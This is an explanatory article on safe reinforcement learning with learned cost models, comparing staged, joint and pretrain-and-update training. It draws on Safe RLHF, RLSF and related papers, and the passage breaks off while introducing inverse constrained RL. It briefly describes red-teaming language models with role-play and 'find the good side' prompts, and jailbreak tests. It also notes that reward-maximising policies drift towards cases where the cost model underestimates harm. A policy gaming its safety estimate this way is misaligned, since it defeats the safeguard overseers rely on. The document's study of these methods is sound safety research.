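# Training a Safety Cost Model Before or Alongside the Policy

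## Learned safety costs and the order of training

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to earn more. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, a cost, and limits how much of it the system may accumulate. Programmers can often write the cost as a formula. When they can't, a separate model learns the cost from people's judgements, and the system uses that model's estimates during training. Developers can finish training the cost model before the system starts to learn, train the two together, or train the cost model first and correct it as the system learns.

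Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, consider a self-driving system with a reward for short travel time, which is easy to define. The cost is harder to define because it would have to cover aggressive lane changes and risky overtakes, take account of every nearby car and pedestrian, and settle questions on which reasonable people differ. Even for a single quantity, such as the gap between cars, it is hard to set a fixed rule. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a gap that is acceptable when merging into slow, dense traffic in good weather is too small at speed in bad weather.

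Rule-based driving scores go wrong in recognisable ways. *DriveCritic* (2025) describes scenes in which such a score marks human drivers down for making little progress when they had good reason to be cautious. The scenes were chosen because the score looked doubtful, so they show the kind of error but not how common it is. People can still judge driving when they cannot write down the rules for judging it. For *WOD-E2E* (2025), a Waymo driving dataset, trained raters score three manoeuvres for the same difficult scene and may deduct extra points at their discretion when one manoeuvre combines several faults.

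### The constrained problem

The system in training is the policy, written π. At each step it observes a state s, such as the positions and speeds of the surrounding cars, and picks an action a, such as braking. For a language model the state is roughly the prompt and the action is the answer. Each step brings a reward r and a true cost c, meaning the harm or rule-breaking that the designers want limited, whether or not anyone can write it down. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. At γ = 0.99, a collision 100 steps away weighs about 0.37 as much as a collision now. The policy's expected totals are

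R(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

C(π) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …]

and the task is to

maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d,

where d is the cost limit. This is a constrained Markov decision process ("Markov" because the next state depends only on the current state and action). Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, credit the framework to Eitan Altman's work of 1999 and describe it as the prevalent one in the field.

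The limit d applies to an average. If d is 20 and costs are not discounted, a policy that incurs a cost of 10 on each of nine drives and 110 on the tenth averages 20 and meets the limit. Liu and colleagues call this a soft constraint. A hard constraint sets d at the lowest possible cost, usually zero, so good drives cannot offset a bad one.

The usual way to solve the problem is to put a price on cost. The price is the Lagrange multiplier λ, which is never negative, and the policy maximises

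R(π) − λ(C(π) − d).

For any fixed λ this is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc at every step. Training alternates between improving the policy and adjusting the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(C(π) − d)),

where η is a small step size. Suppose an overtake adds 3 to the expected reward and 2 to the expected cost. At λ = 1 it is worth making, with a net gain of 1. If the policy's total cost is 27 against a limit of 20, and η is 0.1, the next update raises λ to 1.7, and the same overtake now loses 0.4. When the policy drops below the limit, the price falls again.

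A fixed penalty would be simpler, but somebody has to guess its size. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) used an adjustable multiplier to train a language model to be helpful while limiting harmful answers, and compared it with seven fixed penalties between 0.01 and 100. Very small and very large penalties improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Penalties of 1 and 2 did better, but not as well as the multiplier.

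The multiplier's own weakness is delay. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a policy can break the limit while λ is still adjusting, and that λ can overshoot and make the policy too cautious. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a multiplier-based method crossed the limit repeatedly during training. The paper's own method, which applies the limit to every policy tried during training as well as the final one, stayed within it but gave up some reward. Staying safe throughout training is a stricter requirement than ending with a safe policy, and a schedule could do well on one and badly on the other.

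All of this assumes that somebody can measure C(π). With a learned cost, training has only an estimate, Ĉ(π), and the true excess over the limit splits into two parts:

C(π) − d = [Ĉ(π) − d] + [C(π) − Ĉ(π)].

The multiplier λ acts only on the first bracket. Dai and colleagues, for instance, adjust λ according to a moving average of the cost model's own outputs. If the model scores harmful answers too low, λ settles too low, and nothing flags the error. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) trains policies on costs predicted by a simulated world, but adjusts the multiplier using costs measured in the real environment. That safeguard needs an environment that reports costs. Where the cost exists only in people's judgement, the nearest substitute is to collect more judgements.

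In an experiment in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026), a simulated robot had to reach targets without hitting obstacles, with a cost limit of 20. A policy trained on the real costs ended at 20.70. A policy trained against a standard cost model learned from comparisons ended at a true cost of 26.97, with slightly more reward. Li and colleagues interpret the levelling-off of that cost as a sign that the policy had satisfied its learned constraint. If so, the cost model underestimated the true cost in some cases, and training for reward tends to push a policy towards such cases. Overestimates can instead reduce reward. A third policy, trained against another kind of cost model, finished at a true cost of only 8.20 but earned about a quarter of the reward.

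### Cost models and cost critics

Work on safe reinforcement learning uses two learned objects that are easy to confuse. A cost model estimates the true cost of an action, a stretch of behaviour or an answer. It stands in for the rule that nobody could write. A cost critic estimates the total future cost if a given policy carries on from here:

V(s) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … | start in s and follow π].

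The usual critic takes the cost of each step as given and learns only the forecast.

*Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) shows why predicting a failure is a separate problem from detecting one. In its experiments, simulated robots walk or handle objects, and an indicator marks whether the robot has fallen or dropped what it was holding. A fall is easy to identify, but it is hard to know which movement will lead to one several steps later. An ordinary classifier could learn to label the present moment, they note, but a forecast has to pass information backwards through time. Their critic therefore assigns a value of 1 to a failure, and assigns every other state and action the discounted value expected at the next step. Repeated over many experiences, this raises the estimated risk of the stumble before the fall, and then of the misstep that caused the stumble.

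A critic's forecast also depends on which policy is acting. It will rate a cautious step as dangerous if the policy acts recklessly afterwards. Srinivasan and colleagues found that they had to choose the critic's training data carefully, because data from early, clumsy policies would make it too pessimistic. In principle, a cost model doesn't depend on the policy, because an unsafe action, such as cutting in front of a lorry, is unsafe whichever policy takes it.

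Many systems contain both a cost model and a critic trained on its outputs, and the policy update uses the critic. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* works through a case with a drone that serves a wireless network, at λ = 4. Flying to a busy spot at high power is expected to bring 5.2 more reward and 1.4 more cost than the drone's average behaviour, for a net score of −0.4. Hovering at moderate power is expected to bring 2.8 more reward and 0.2 more cost, for a net score of 2.0. If a cost model had put the first option's extra cost at 0.5 instead of 1.4, its score would be 3.2 and the drone would fly to the busy spot.

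Critics and learned cost models differ most in how their mistakes are found and corrected. If a critic predicts a cost of 2 and the actual cost is 9, further experience corrects it without human input. But if a cost model rates a dangerous overtake as safe, the simulator provides nothing to reveal the error, so correcting it takes another human judgement. Part of the experimental evidence on training order comes from critics in settings where the cost of each step was known, so it applies to cost models only by argument. That argument is plausible where the problem is a policy seeking out low cost estimates, and weaker where a critic recovered because the environment kept providing real costs.

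### What people supply

The simplest form of supervision is the safety label, a judgement that one piece of behaviour is safe or unsafe. Chirra and colleagues divide each run into segments and label a segment unsafe if any moment in it is. Longer segments save the evaluator work, but they also cause more harmless moments to be labelled unsafe, which pushes the cost model towards overestimates. In their driving tests they had to label each step individually, because the untrained policy drove so badly that any longer segment would have been unsafe.

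A preference pair is a judgement that one of two pieces of behaviour is safer or better than the other. The standard way to learn from such pairs is the Bradley–Terry model, which sets the probability that people find the first safer at σ(Ĉ₂ − Ĉ₁). Here Ĉ₁ and Ĉ₂ are the two estimated costs, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. Adding 10 to every estimate leaves every probability unchanged, so comparisons alone cannot determine where the limit lies. Dai et al. and Li et al. therefore add safety labels and treat an estimated cost of zero as the border between safe and unsafe.

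Even then the average can be wrong. The earlier policy had nine drives at 10 and one at 110. A cost model that scored the bad drive at 25 would correctly rank it last and class it as over the limit of 20, but it would put the average at 11.5 instead of 20. The policy could then take far more risks before λ began to rise. Li and colleagues argue that comparison-based models tend to underestimate the average in this way, because real costs often include a few very bad runs and the learned costs are too evenly spread.

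The third source is demonstrations, in which experts perform the task and the learner infers the constraint from what they avoid. If no expert took an available shorter route, something presumably ruled it out. Liu and colleagues explain that this inference usually requires a known reward, since many combinations of reward and constraint could explain the same behaviour. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) objects that both these methods and those that collect separate preferences for safety assume a clean split between task and safety, although ordinary preferences mix the two.

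Human judgement is also noisy. Dai and colleagues had annotators check each answer against 14 categories of harm and then rank answers for safety, and the annotators agreed with one another about 67% of the time on safety. Robot and driving experiments can avoid this noise. Chirra and colleagues used a script with access to a hidden, written cost function as the evaluator. This lets researchers measure true cost exactly, which is hard with real people, but it leaves out the disagreements that made a learned cost necessary.

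### Three schedules

| Schedule | What trains when | Where the labels come from | Can the cost model change after the policy starts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged training | Cost model first, then the policy | Behaviour collected beforehand, usually from earlier policies | No |
| Joint training | Both start untrained and update in alternation or at once | Mostly the current policy's own behaviour | Yes, from the first round |
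| Pretrain-and-update | Cost model first, then the policy, with corrections to the cost model along the way | An earlier collection, then fresh samples from the current policy | Yes, when new labels arrive |

Dai and colleagues use the staged schedule, fitting the cost model to human judgements and then holding it fixed while the language model trains. Chirra and colleagues train the cost model and policy jointly. Most methods that learn from demonstrations also do this, although in those methods the experts' examples stay the same and only the policy's behaviour is new. Li and colleagues, who pretrain the cost model and then update it, report that most preference-based methods outside language modelling use the joint schedule.

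The line between staged training and pretrain-and-update is not sharp. Dai and colleagues ran their whole procedure three times, each time collecting new answers from the latest model and fitting a new cost model to them. The cost model stayed fixed within each round. With enough short rounds, staged training would become close to pretrain-and-update.

Labels gathered before policy training can cover a wide range of behaviour, including dangers that a half-trained policy would not encounter, but the finished policy may act unlike anything in the collection. This gap between the behaviour a model was trained on and the behaviour it later has to evaluate is called distribution shift. Labels gathered during policy training stay close to what the policy currently does, but evaluators must be available throughout, and the cost model has had almost no training at first.

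The schedules must be compared by which one yields a policy whose true cost, C(π), stays at or below the limit d, given the same limit and a similar amount of human labelling. Estimated cost, Ĉ(π), is not enough to compare them, because each schedule can produce a policy that its own cost model scores below the limit.

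## Training the cost model first, then the policy

Safe RLHF is a detailed example of staged training on a language model. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common way to train a chatbot on people's preferences. People compare answers, a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Dai and colleagues added a second learned model, the cost model, which gives each complete answer a single number for harm, and they used that number as a constraint.

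### Collecting answers and judgements

Dai and colleagues started with Alpaca-7B, a version of Meta's LLaMA-7B trained to follow instructions on 52,000 examples. They chose it partly because it gave both harmful and harmless answers to the same prompt, which annotators could then compare. The first round used 5,318 prompts, about 3,900 of them related to safety. The model generated three to six answers for each prompt. Six answers make 15 possible pairs, so these prompts produced 31,335 pairs in total.

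A data company recruited about 200 candidate annotators, and 70 passed a test that required 90% agreement with the researchers' answer key. Those 70 labelled each answer safe or unsafe, then ranked the answers to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If a user asks for help becoming a serial killer, for example, a refusal ranks first for harmlessness and a detailed plan ranks first for helpfulness.

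Separate rankings were easier to make and more informative. When annotators gave one overall preference, they agreed with one another 61.65% of the time, less often than when they judged safety or helpfulness alone. A model trained on the overall preferences became more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than under Safe RLHF. A constraint on harm would need separate scores anyway, because a score that mixes harm with helpfulness can't be used to limit harm.

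### A cost model with a zero point

The reward model and the cost model both began as copies of LLaMA-7B, with the last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. The reward model learned from the helpfulness rankings through the Bradley–Terry formula. The cost model used the same formula for the harmlessness rankings and added the safety labels. Take two answers to one prompt, where y₁ is the more harmful. Let s be +1 for an answer labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. The loss, which training tries to make small, is

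L = −log σ(Ĉ(y₁) − Ĉ(y₂)) − log σ(s₁Ĉ(y₁)) − log σ(s₂Ĉ(y₂)).

The first term compares the two answers and shrinks as the more harmful one's score rises above the other's. The last two are sign terms, which shrink as unsafe answers' scores rise above zero and safe answers' scores fall below it. Dai and colleagues interpret each sign term as another comparison, between the real answer and an imaginary one with a cost of zero, exactly on the border between safe and unsafe.

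Suppose the refusal is labelled safe and the detailed plan unsafe. The table gives the loss for three sets of scores a cost model might assign them.

| Score of refusal | Score of plan | Comparison term | Sign term, refusal | Sign term, plan | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.13 | 1.31 | 0.05 | 1.49 |
| −1 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.75 |
| −3 | 3 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

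In the first row the ranking is already right, but the refusal has a positive score and so counts as unsafe. Subtracting 2 from both scores leaves the comparison term unchanged and halves the total. Moving the scores further apart, on opposite sides of zero, reduces all three terms.

A reward model can do without the sign terms. If every answer scored 10 points higher, the best policy would stay the same. This holds even if the added points differ from prompt to prompt, because the policy doesn't control the prompts. In a constraint, however, such a shift changes whether a policy appears to meet the limit. Annotators also compare only answers to the same prompt, so their rankings don't show whether the worse answer to a cooking question is more or less harmful than the better answer to a question about weapons. An average cost over both prompts therefore has no clear meaning until something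 sets a common zero.

Dai and colleagues tested this by training a cost model on the first round's rankings alone. It predicted 69.5% of the annotators' rankings but only 55.4% of their safety labels. About half the answers in that round's pairs were unsafe, so 55.4% is close to chance, and no cut-off separated the safe answers from the unsafe ones. Adding the sign terms raised accuracy to 74.47% on rankings and 95.62% on safety labels.

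*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a related dataset from the same group. Annotators had to rank every harmless answer above every harmful one, so a ranking could never contradict a safety label. In the larger version of the dataset, which had several annotators per answer, annotators agreed on 81.68% of the safety labels, which fix the zero point, but only 60.91% of the harmlessness rankings.

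### Training the policy against both models

Once both models are trained and frozen, policy training begins. The language model answers a batch of prompts, the two models score the answers, and the PPO-Lagrangian algorithm updates the policy. PPO, or proximal policy optimisation, is a reinforcement learning method that limits how much a single update can change the policy. "Lagrangian" refers to λ, an adjustable weight on the cost.

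Dai and colleagues divide the update by 1 + λ, so that a high price doesn't also make the updates larger. At λ = 1 reward and cost have equal weight, and at λ = 4 cost has 80% of the weight. The price itself changes by

ln λ ← ln λ + αλ(Ĉ(π) − d),

where α is a small step size and Ĉ(π) is a moving average of the cost model's scores. Working with the logarithm keeps λ above zero. At λ = 1 and α = 0.01, the value in the first round, an average cost 2 points above the limit raises λ by about 2%.

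The limit d, which again applies to the average, was 0 in the first round and −3 in the next two. A limit of 0 allows a policy to give harmful answers with a score of 3 half the time if the other half score −3, but a limit of −3 rules out that mix.

Two further terms keep the policy near its starting point. One penalises it for drifting from the model it was at the start of the round, and the other continues to train it on the original instruction examples. Such terms usually serve to keep the language fluent and the training stable. They also help staged training, because answers close to the earlier model's are more like the ones annotators judged.

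### Three rounds of staged training

The three rounds of Safe RLHF produced models named Beaver-v1, v2 and v3. Before the second and third rounds, researchers red-teamed the latest model, meaning they tried to provoke it into harmful answers, and added the successful prompts to the collection. Some attacks asked the model to play a role, and others asked it to find the good side of something harmful. For example, Beaver-v2 would answer no when asked directly whether restricting education is beneficial, but could list the advantages when told to explain them.

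| Round | Red-team prompts | Answer pairs | Pairs with both answers unsafe | Cost model: rankings predicted | Cost model: safety labels predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 31,335 | 44% | 74.47% | 95.62% |
| 2 | 464 | 30,523 | 21% | 76.07% | 84.54% |
| 3 | 636 | 33,300 | 6% | 74.17% | 85.88% |

In Safe RLHF, the researchers keep the cost model fixed within each round and replace it between rounds with one trained on the latest policy's answers. The paper is therefore evidence for training the cost model before the policy and updating it after each round, but it doesn't test a single cost model frozen from start to finish.

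As the policy improved, it produced fewer harmful answers for the cost model to learn from. Pairs in which both answers were unsafe fell from 44% to 6% of the collection, though red-teaming partly made up for the loss. Accuracy on safety labels fell after the first round, perhaps because the remaining failures were subtler. The later accuracy figures are hard to interpret without separate error rates for safe and unsafe answers. About 89% of the answers in the third round's pairs were safe. If the test data had the same mix, a model that labeled every answer safe would exceed the cost model's 85.88% accuracy while missing every harmful answer.

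Annotators judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers to a set of evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. When people compared the models' answers directly, Beaver-v3's Elo rating was about 238 points higher than Alpaca-7B's for harmlessness and 364 points higher for helpfulness. A lead of 238 points corresponds to winning about four comparisons in five. The evaluation prompts included a tenth of those found by red-teaming, so the test covered some of the attacks that had worked on earlier versions.

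Part of that gain would probably have come without a cost model. In a later comparison by Li and colleagues, a language model trained for helpfulness alone beat its starting point on harmlessness 60.7% of the time, compared with 76.5% for Safe RLHF. Their method, which changes the cost loss, reached 82.1%. The cost model seems to have improved harmlessness beyond what ordinary preference training achieved, but neither experiment varied the order of training while keeping the labels and the loss the same.

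Dai and colleagues also trained a "unified" cost model on data from all three rounds and used it to evaluate the finished policies. They explain that they could not have trained one policy against it from the beginning because the later prompts came from researchers attacking the intermediate models. Collecting some of the data for a good cost model therefore required a partly trained policy.

### Why developers train the cost model first

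Training the cost model first has a practical advantage, because developers can test it before anything relies on it. For example, the model trained on rankings alone had 55.4% accuracy on safety labels. This showed, without training a language model, that it was unfit to enforce a limit.

A test can also check whether the cost model's zero point matches where people start to judge answers unsafe. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, asked annotators to grade answers for safety, with grades of 3 and below counting as unsafe. The cost model's scores followed the grades and crossed zero between 3 and 4, the annotators' boundary between unsafe and safe. This is stronger evidence than ranking accuracy, because a constrained policy depends on where that boundary lies. The test still covers only the answers the testers chose, and a policy in training may produce others.

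A frozen cost model also gives the policy a fixed target. If the average estimated cost falls from 2 to −1 during staged training, the policy's answers must have changed, because the scoring has not. In joint training, the same fall could come from safer answers or from the cost model scoring the same answers lower. Developers then need a fixed set of labelled answers, or new human judgements, to tell which happened. The fixed target also makes comparisons between training methods cleaner. When Dai and colleagues compared fixed penalties with the multiplier, they could use the same reward and cost models throughout, so differences in the results came from how the methods balanced the two scores.

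Checking labels in bulk takes time. In the Safe RLHF project, annotators worked through batches, which their company's reviewers then checked. The researchers inspected at least 10% of each batch and accepted it only if they agreed with at least 90% of the judgements they sampled. Unclear cases went to regular meetings. This kind of checking is easier to arrange when no training run depends on the next label.

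A finished cost model can be used in more than one project. PKU-Alignment's *Constrained Value-Aligned LLM via Safe RLHF* offers trained reward and cost models for download. *PKU-SafeRLHF* used its models to score several families of language models, including Llama and Gemma. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used the unified Beaver cost model to measure harm while training Pythia-70m, a language model with about a hundredth of Alpaca-7B's parameters. Reusing a cost model avoids a new round of annotation, but the original accuracy figures may not hold for a language model whose answers look very different.

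These advantages make it easier for the people running the training to find errors before policy training starts. They don't ensure that the policy will avoid the remaining errors, and they aren't evidence that staging produces safer policies.

### Later versions of the method

Recent work has mostly changed the cost model or the penalty. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) changed both, but still finished training the cost model before training the policy against it. Their cost model is a classifier trained only on safety labels, not rankings. They fine-tuned the last six layers of a LLaMA-2 chat model on 2,500 labelled prompts and answers to output a score from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe).

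They give two reasons for dropping the rankings. The first is that five answers to a prompt have five safety labels but ten comparisons, so the comparisons could overwhelm the labels and push a safe answer above zero merely because another answer was safer. Dai and colleagues' loss largely avoids this problem because it includes both answers' labels in every pair, so the number of label terms grows with the number of comparisons. If a safe answer's score has risen to exactly zero and it is paired with a safer one below zero, its sign term pulls the score down with a force of 0.5 and the comparison pushes it up with a force of less than 0.5, so the net effect is to lower the score. A real network can still put an answer on the wrong side of zero, since changing one score also changes others, but the number of pairs isn't enough to explain the error.

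The second reason is empirical and more persuasive. Pandit and colleagues found that the Safe RLHF cost model reacted to alarming words regardless of context. For example, when a novelist asked how a character could pick a lock, it classed an answer that suggested calling a locksmith as unsafe. The researchers then ran both the old and new cost models on the Safe RLHF policy's answers to 1,000 prompts. The old model classed only 94 answers as safe, and human experts agreed on 86 of them. The new model classed 786 as safe, and the experts agreed on 714.

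The older model therefore overestimated cost on hundreds of acceptable answers. Dai and colleagues had measured much higher accuracy on their own data, and a different mix of prompts may explain part of the gap. But the new model also passed 72 answers that the experts considered harmful, compared with 8 for the old one. The harmful share of passed answers was similar for both models, at 8% to 9%, but a policy trained to maximize reward would have more underestimates to exploit in the new model.

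Earlier evidence favored rankings. *BeaverTails* replaced the ranking-based cost model with 14 classifiers, one for each category of harm. The resulting policy beat Alpaca-7B on harmlessness 64.50% of the time when the cost was the highest of the 14 probabilities, and 59.07% when it was their average. The policy trained with the ranking-based model won 82.57% of the time. The two studies used different classifiers and different data, so they don't show whether a cost model needs rankings. They suggest that the quality and coverage of the labels matter at least as much as the form of the loss.

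*Certifiable Safe RLHF* also replaces the changing multiplier with a fixed one that applies only above the limit. The policy maximises

R̂(π) − λ max(0, Ĉ(π) − d),

where R̂(π) is the average score from the reward model. An ordinary fixed penalty keeps pressing on a policy that is already safe enough, and this one stops at the limit. If λ is large enough, no possible gain in reward can make up for a given excess in cost, which is the source of the guarantee in the method's name. In practice the researchers chose a moderate λ by trial. The guarantee also covers only the average estimated cost, so an error in the cost model passes straight through it.

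Human judges compared the new policy with Safe RLHF on 1,172 prompts. For harmlessness, they preferred the new policy in 677 cases and Safe RLHF in 455. For helpfulness, the counts were 602 and 503. A separate test used 120 jailbreaks, prompts that disguise a harmful request as an innocent one. The new policy gave 106 safe answers and Safe RLHF gave 22, but these answers were scored with the same cost model used to train the new policy. The human comparison is better evidence, and it shows a smaller advantage.

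*Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extends the staged method to models that take images as well as text. It keeps the comparison and sign terms and adds a weight with which developers set how much the safety labels count. It also caps λ, because uncapped updates could reduce the model's output to gibberish. During training, λ rose quickly to the cap, stayed there while harmful answers became rarer, and later fell towards zero. On the project's own test set, GPT-4o rated the trained version of one model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, above the original in 57.9% of safety comparisons and 77.0% of helpfulness comparisons.

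Other successors change the constraint. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists one that requires the limit to hold with high confidence and another that constrains the whole distribution of costs. Its own method leaves the language model unchanged and trades off reward against cost while the model is writing an answer.

*Safe RLHF-V* also measured how its cost model improved with more data, which few of these projects report. With 5,000 preference pairs, the reward model correctly predicted 82.2% of helpfulness rankings, while the cost model predicted 54.5% of safety rankings, barely better than chance, and 66.1% of safety labels. The cost model's accuracy rose to 76.6% on rankings and 87.8% on labels with 10,000 pairs, and to 80.4% and 89.7% with 30,000. A team that trains the cost model first can see when it is weak and collect more labels before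 training the policy. If both start untrained, the policy's early training relies on the cost model when it is least accurate.

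## Training the cost model and the policy together

Developers who train the cost model and the policy together accept a weak cost model at first so that the labels stay current as the policy changes.

### A loop built on safety labels

Chirra and colleagues call their joint method Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback, or RLSF. It begins with an untrained policy, an untrained classifier that estimates whether each state and action is safe, and an empty store of labels. Each round then goes as follows:

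1. The current policy runs for a fixed number of episodes (attempts at the task) and earns rewards from the simulator.
2. A program picks out the episodes that contain enough unfamiliar states.
3. The evaluator watches those episodes and marks each segment safe or unsafe. The new labels join all the earlier ones.
4. The classifier trains on random samples from the whole store.
5. The classifier gives every step in the round a cost of 0 or 1, including steps the evaluator never saw.
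6. PPO-Lagrangian updates the policy, using the real rewards and the estimated costs.

To find unfamiliar states, the program converts each state into a short string of bits, chosen so that similar states usually share a string. It counts how often each string has appeared in the labelled episodes. A state is novel if its count is zero, and an episode is novel if it contains at least a set number of novel states. This method assumes that a classifier is most likely to be wrong about states it has never trained on. In a check of that assumption, predictions were indeed less accurate on novel episodes than on familiar ones. The program also requests fewer labels over time without a schedule, because the policy visits fewer new states once its behaviour changes less.

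In one comparison, this rule produced about 1,950 queries. The researchers gave four other rules 2,000 queries each, and all four led to worse results. Those rules chose episodes either at random or by the classifier's uncertainty, at either a steady or a falling rate.

Each query shows the evaluator a whole episode, which may need one label or a thousand. Across the 11 benchmark tasks, the average number of episodes shown ranged from 647 to 7,892. In Point Circle, the evaluator gave one label per episode, so about 890 episodes needed about 890 labels. In Point Goal, the robot touches obstacles so briefly that the evaluator had to label every step, so 7,892 episodes of 1,000 steps each needed almost 7.9 million labels. The evaluator was a script, and collecting that many labels from people would be impractical.

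### How safe moments get unsafe labels

A single label for a long segment doesn't show which step was unsafe. If the classifier estimates that step i is safe with probability pᵢ, its estimate that the whole segment is safe is the product p₁p₂…pₙ, which shrinks quickly as steps are added. With a probability of 0.98 at each of 500 steps, the product is about 0.00004. When Chirra and colleagues fitted this product directly, the gradients (the values used to update the network) either exploded or vanished.

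They therefore swapped one term. The probability that a segment is unsafe is 1 − p₁p₂…pₙ, and they replaced it with (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). The logarithm of that product is a sum over single steps, which gives a surrogate loss of

L = −Σ log p(s, a) over steps in safe segments − Σ log(1 − p(s, a)) over steps in unsafe segments.

In effect, every step gets the label of its segment. If a robot moves correctly for the first 499 steps of a segment and crosses a boundary on the 500th, all 500 steps are labeled "unsafe", and 499 of those labels are wrong.

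The method relies on harmless steps turning up in clean episodes too. Their labels then conflict, and the best-fitting classifier settles on the share that are safe:

p(s, a) = n_safe / (n_safe + n_unsafe),

where the two counts are the number of times the step appears in safe and in unsafe segments. A step with 30 safe appearances and 20 unsafe ones gets 0.6, which is above the cut-off of one half, so its cost is 0. With 20 safe and 30 unsafe appearances it gets 0.4, and the classifier charges a cost of 1 for harmless behaviour. A truly unsafe step never appears in a safe segment, so its estimate is 0 and its cost is always 1.

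All the errors are therefore overestimates. The researchers use this to guarantee that if the estimated total cost is never lower than the true one, any policy that meets the limit on estimated cost also meets it on true cost.

The proof assumes that the labels cover every state and that the classifier fits them as well as possible. Where there are no labels, the formula above is zero divided by zero. A neural network still outputs a number there, based on similar states it has trained on, and that number can be too low. Early in training, most states have no labels because the evaluator has only seen an untrained policy moving around near its starting point. A policy trained to maximize reward tends to move into these unlabeled states. The guarantee would also fail if the evaluator missed a real violation, though the scripted evaluator never did.

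Overestimates can also persist. When the researchers kept only about the last two rounds of labels, the policies became too cautious. They suggest that discarding old labels made the classifier forget which regions were unsafe, and that a feedback loop sustained the errors. If the classifier wrongly marks a region as unsafe, the policy avoids it, so the evaluator never labels the episodes that would correct the mistake. If it wrongly marks a region as safe, the policy goes there and the evaluator labels the result. On this account, joint training corrects underestimates more readily than overestimates, but only after the policy has entered an unsafe region, which is harmless in a simulator.

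One remedy is to loosen the limit to allow for the bias. In Car Circle, where overestimation was relatively high, larger allowances gave better results. But the right allowance depends on the size of the bias, which nobody knows in advance, and an allowance larger than the bias removes the guarantee.

### Results and the transfer test

In the 11 tasks, simulated robots must stay inside a region, keep below a set speed or avoid obstacles. Seven tasks have a cost limit of zero and four allow some cost. Chirra and colleagues compared the average of six RLSF runs with the best single run of PPO-Lagrangian trained on the true cost, a comparison that favours PPO-Lagrangian. By their count, RLSF reached about 80% of that run's performance on seven tasks. The table shows selected results. For tasks with a limit of zero, it gives cost as the share of steps that broke the rule.

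| Task | Cost limit | Reward, true cost known | Reward, RLSF | Cost, true cost known | Cost, RLSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle | 0 | 45.26 | 36.42 | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Car Circle | 0 | 14.34 | 9.37 | 0.84% | 0.54% |
| HalfCheetah | 0 | 2,786.71 | 2,112.63 | 0.42% | 0.06% |
| Walker2d | 0 | 2,947.25 | 2,783.29 | 0.16% | 0.05% |
| Point Goal | 40 | 26.16 | 24.65 | 34.19 | 35.08 |
| Car Goal | 40 | 27.37 | 24.28 | 41.67 | 41.25 |
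| Point Push | 35 | 6.00 | 2.68 | 26.08 | 30.51 |

RLSF mostly kept close to the cost limit, but this reduced its reward. The reduction was small when the evaluator labelled every step of Point Goal and Car Goal, and large in Point Push, where the robot must also move a block. Among the four tasks with a limit above zero, RLSF exceeded the limit only in Car Goal, as did the policy trained on the true cost.

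Two rival methods had no cost model and instead steered the policy towards good episodes and away from bad ones. They did worse than RLSF overall, even though they had a label for every episode. In a swimming task, one of them broke the rule on 92.8% of steps, compared with 0.01% for RLSF. This is good evidence for learning an explicit cost, but not about training order, because no rival finished its cost model before the policy started training. Li, Ruan and Geng later used RLSF as a baseline for a cost model that they pretrained and then updated. They also learn the limit d, which RLSF takes as given.

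The driving tests covered a blocked road, a lane change and an overtake into an oncoming lane. The reward already included a penalty of 100 for a collision and smaller ones for leaving the road or driving backwards. A policy trained on that reward alone still committed far more violations than one trained with RLSF, which committed about as many as a PPO-Lagrangian policy trained with the true cost.

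The transfer test bears more directly on the order of training. Chirra and colleagues froze the cost functions that RLSF had learned with a simple robot, Point, and used them to train a harder-to-control robot, Doggo, from scratch without new labels. For this to work, the cost functions could use only information about the surroundings, such as distances to obstacles, and not about the robot's own motion. In the Circle task, Doggo earned a reward of 2.00 and broke the rule on 0.18% of steps, compared with 2.69 and 0.63% when trained on the true cost. In the Goal task, where the cost limit was 40, it earned 1.20 at a cost of 37.31, compared with 1.45 at 40.86 when trained on the true cost.

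Doggo's cost model was finished and frozen before Doggo began training. Its labels had been collected earlier, during joint training with Point. The evaluator saw Point's behavior both as a beginner and as a competent policy, which probably gave the classifier better coverage than a single batch from one policy would have. The test was small and fairly easy, with two tasks, three runs of each, and obstacles equally dangerous to either robot, but it shows that a frozen cost model can be good enough for a policy it never trained alongside.

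### Inferring constraints from demonstrations

With RLSF, an evaluator has to watch the policy misbehave. Demonstrations remove this need, because experts show acceptable behaviour once and a program compares the policy's behaviour with theirs. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two bridges. The lower bridge is the quickest way to the goal in the simulator, but in the real world a lion occupies it, so the expert takes the upper one.

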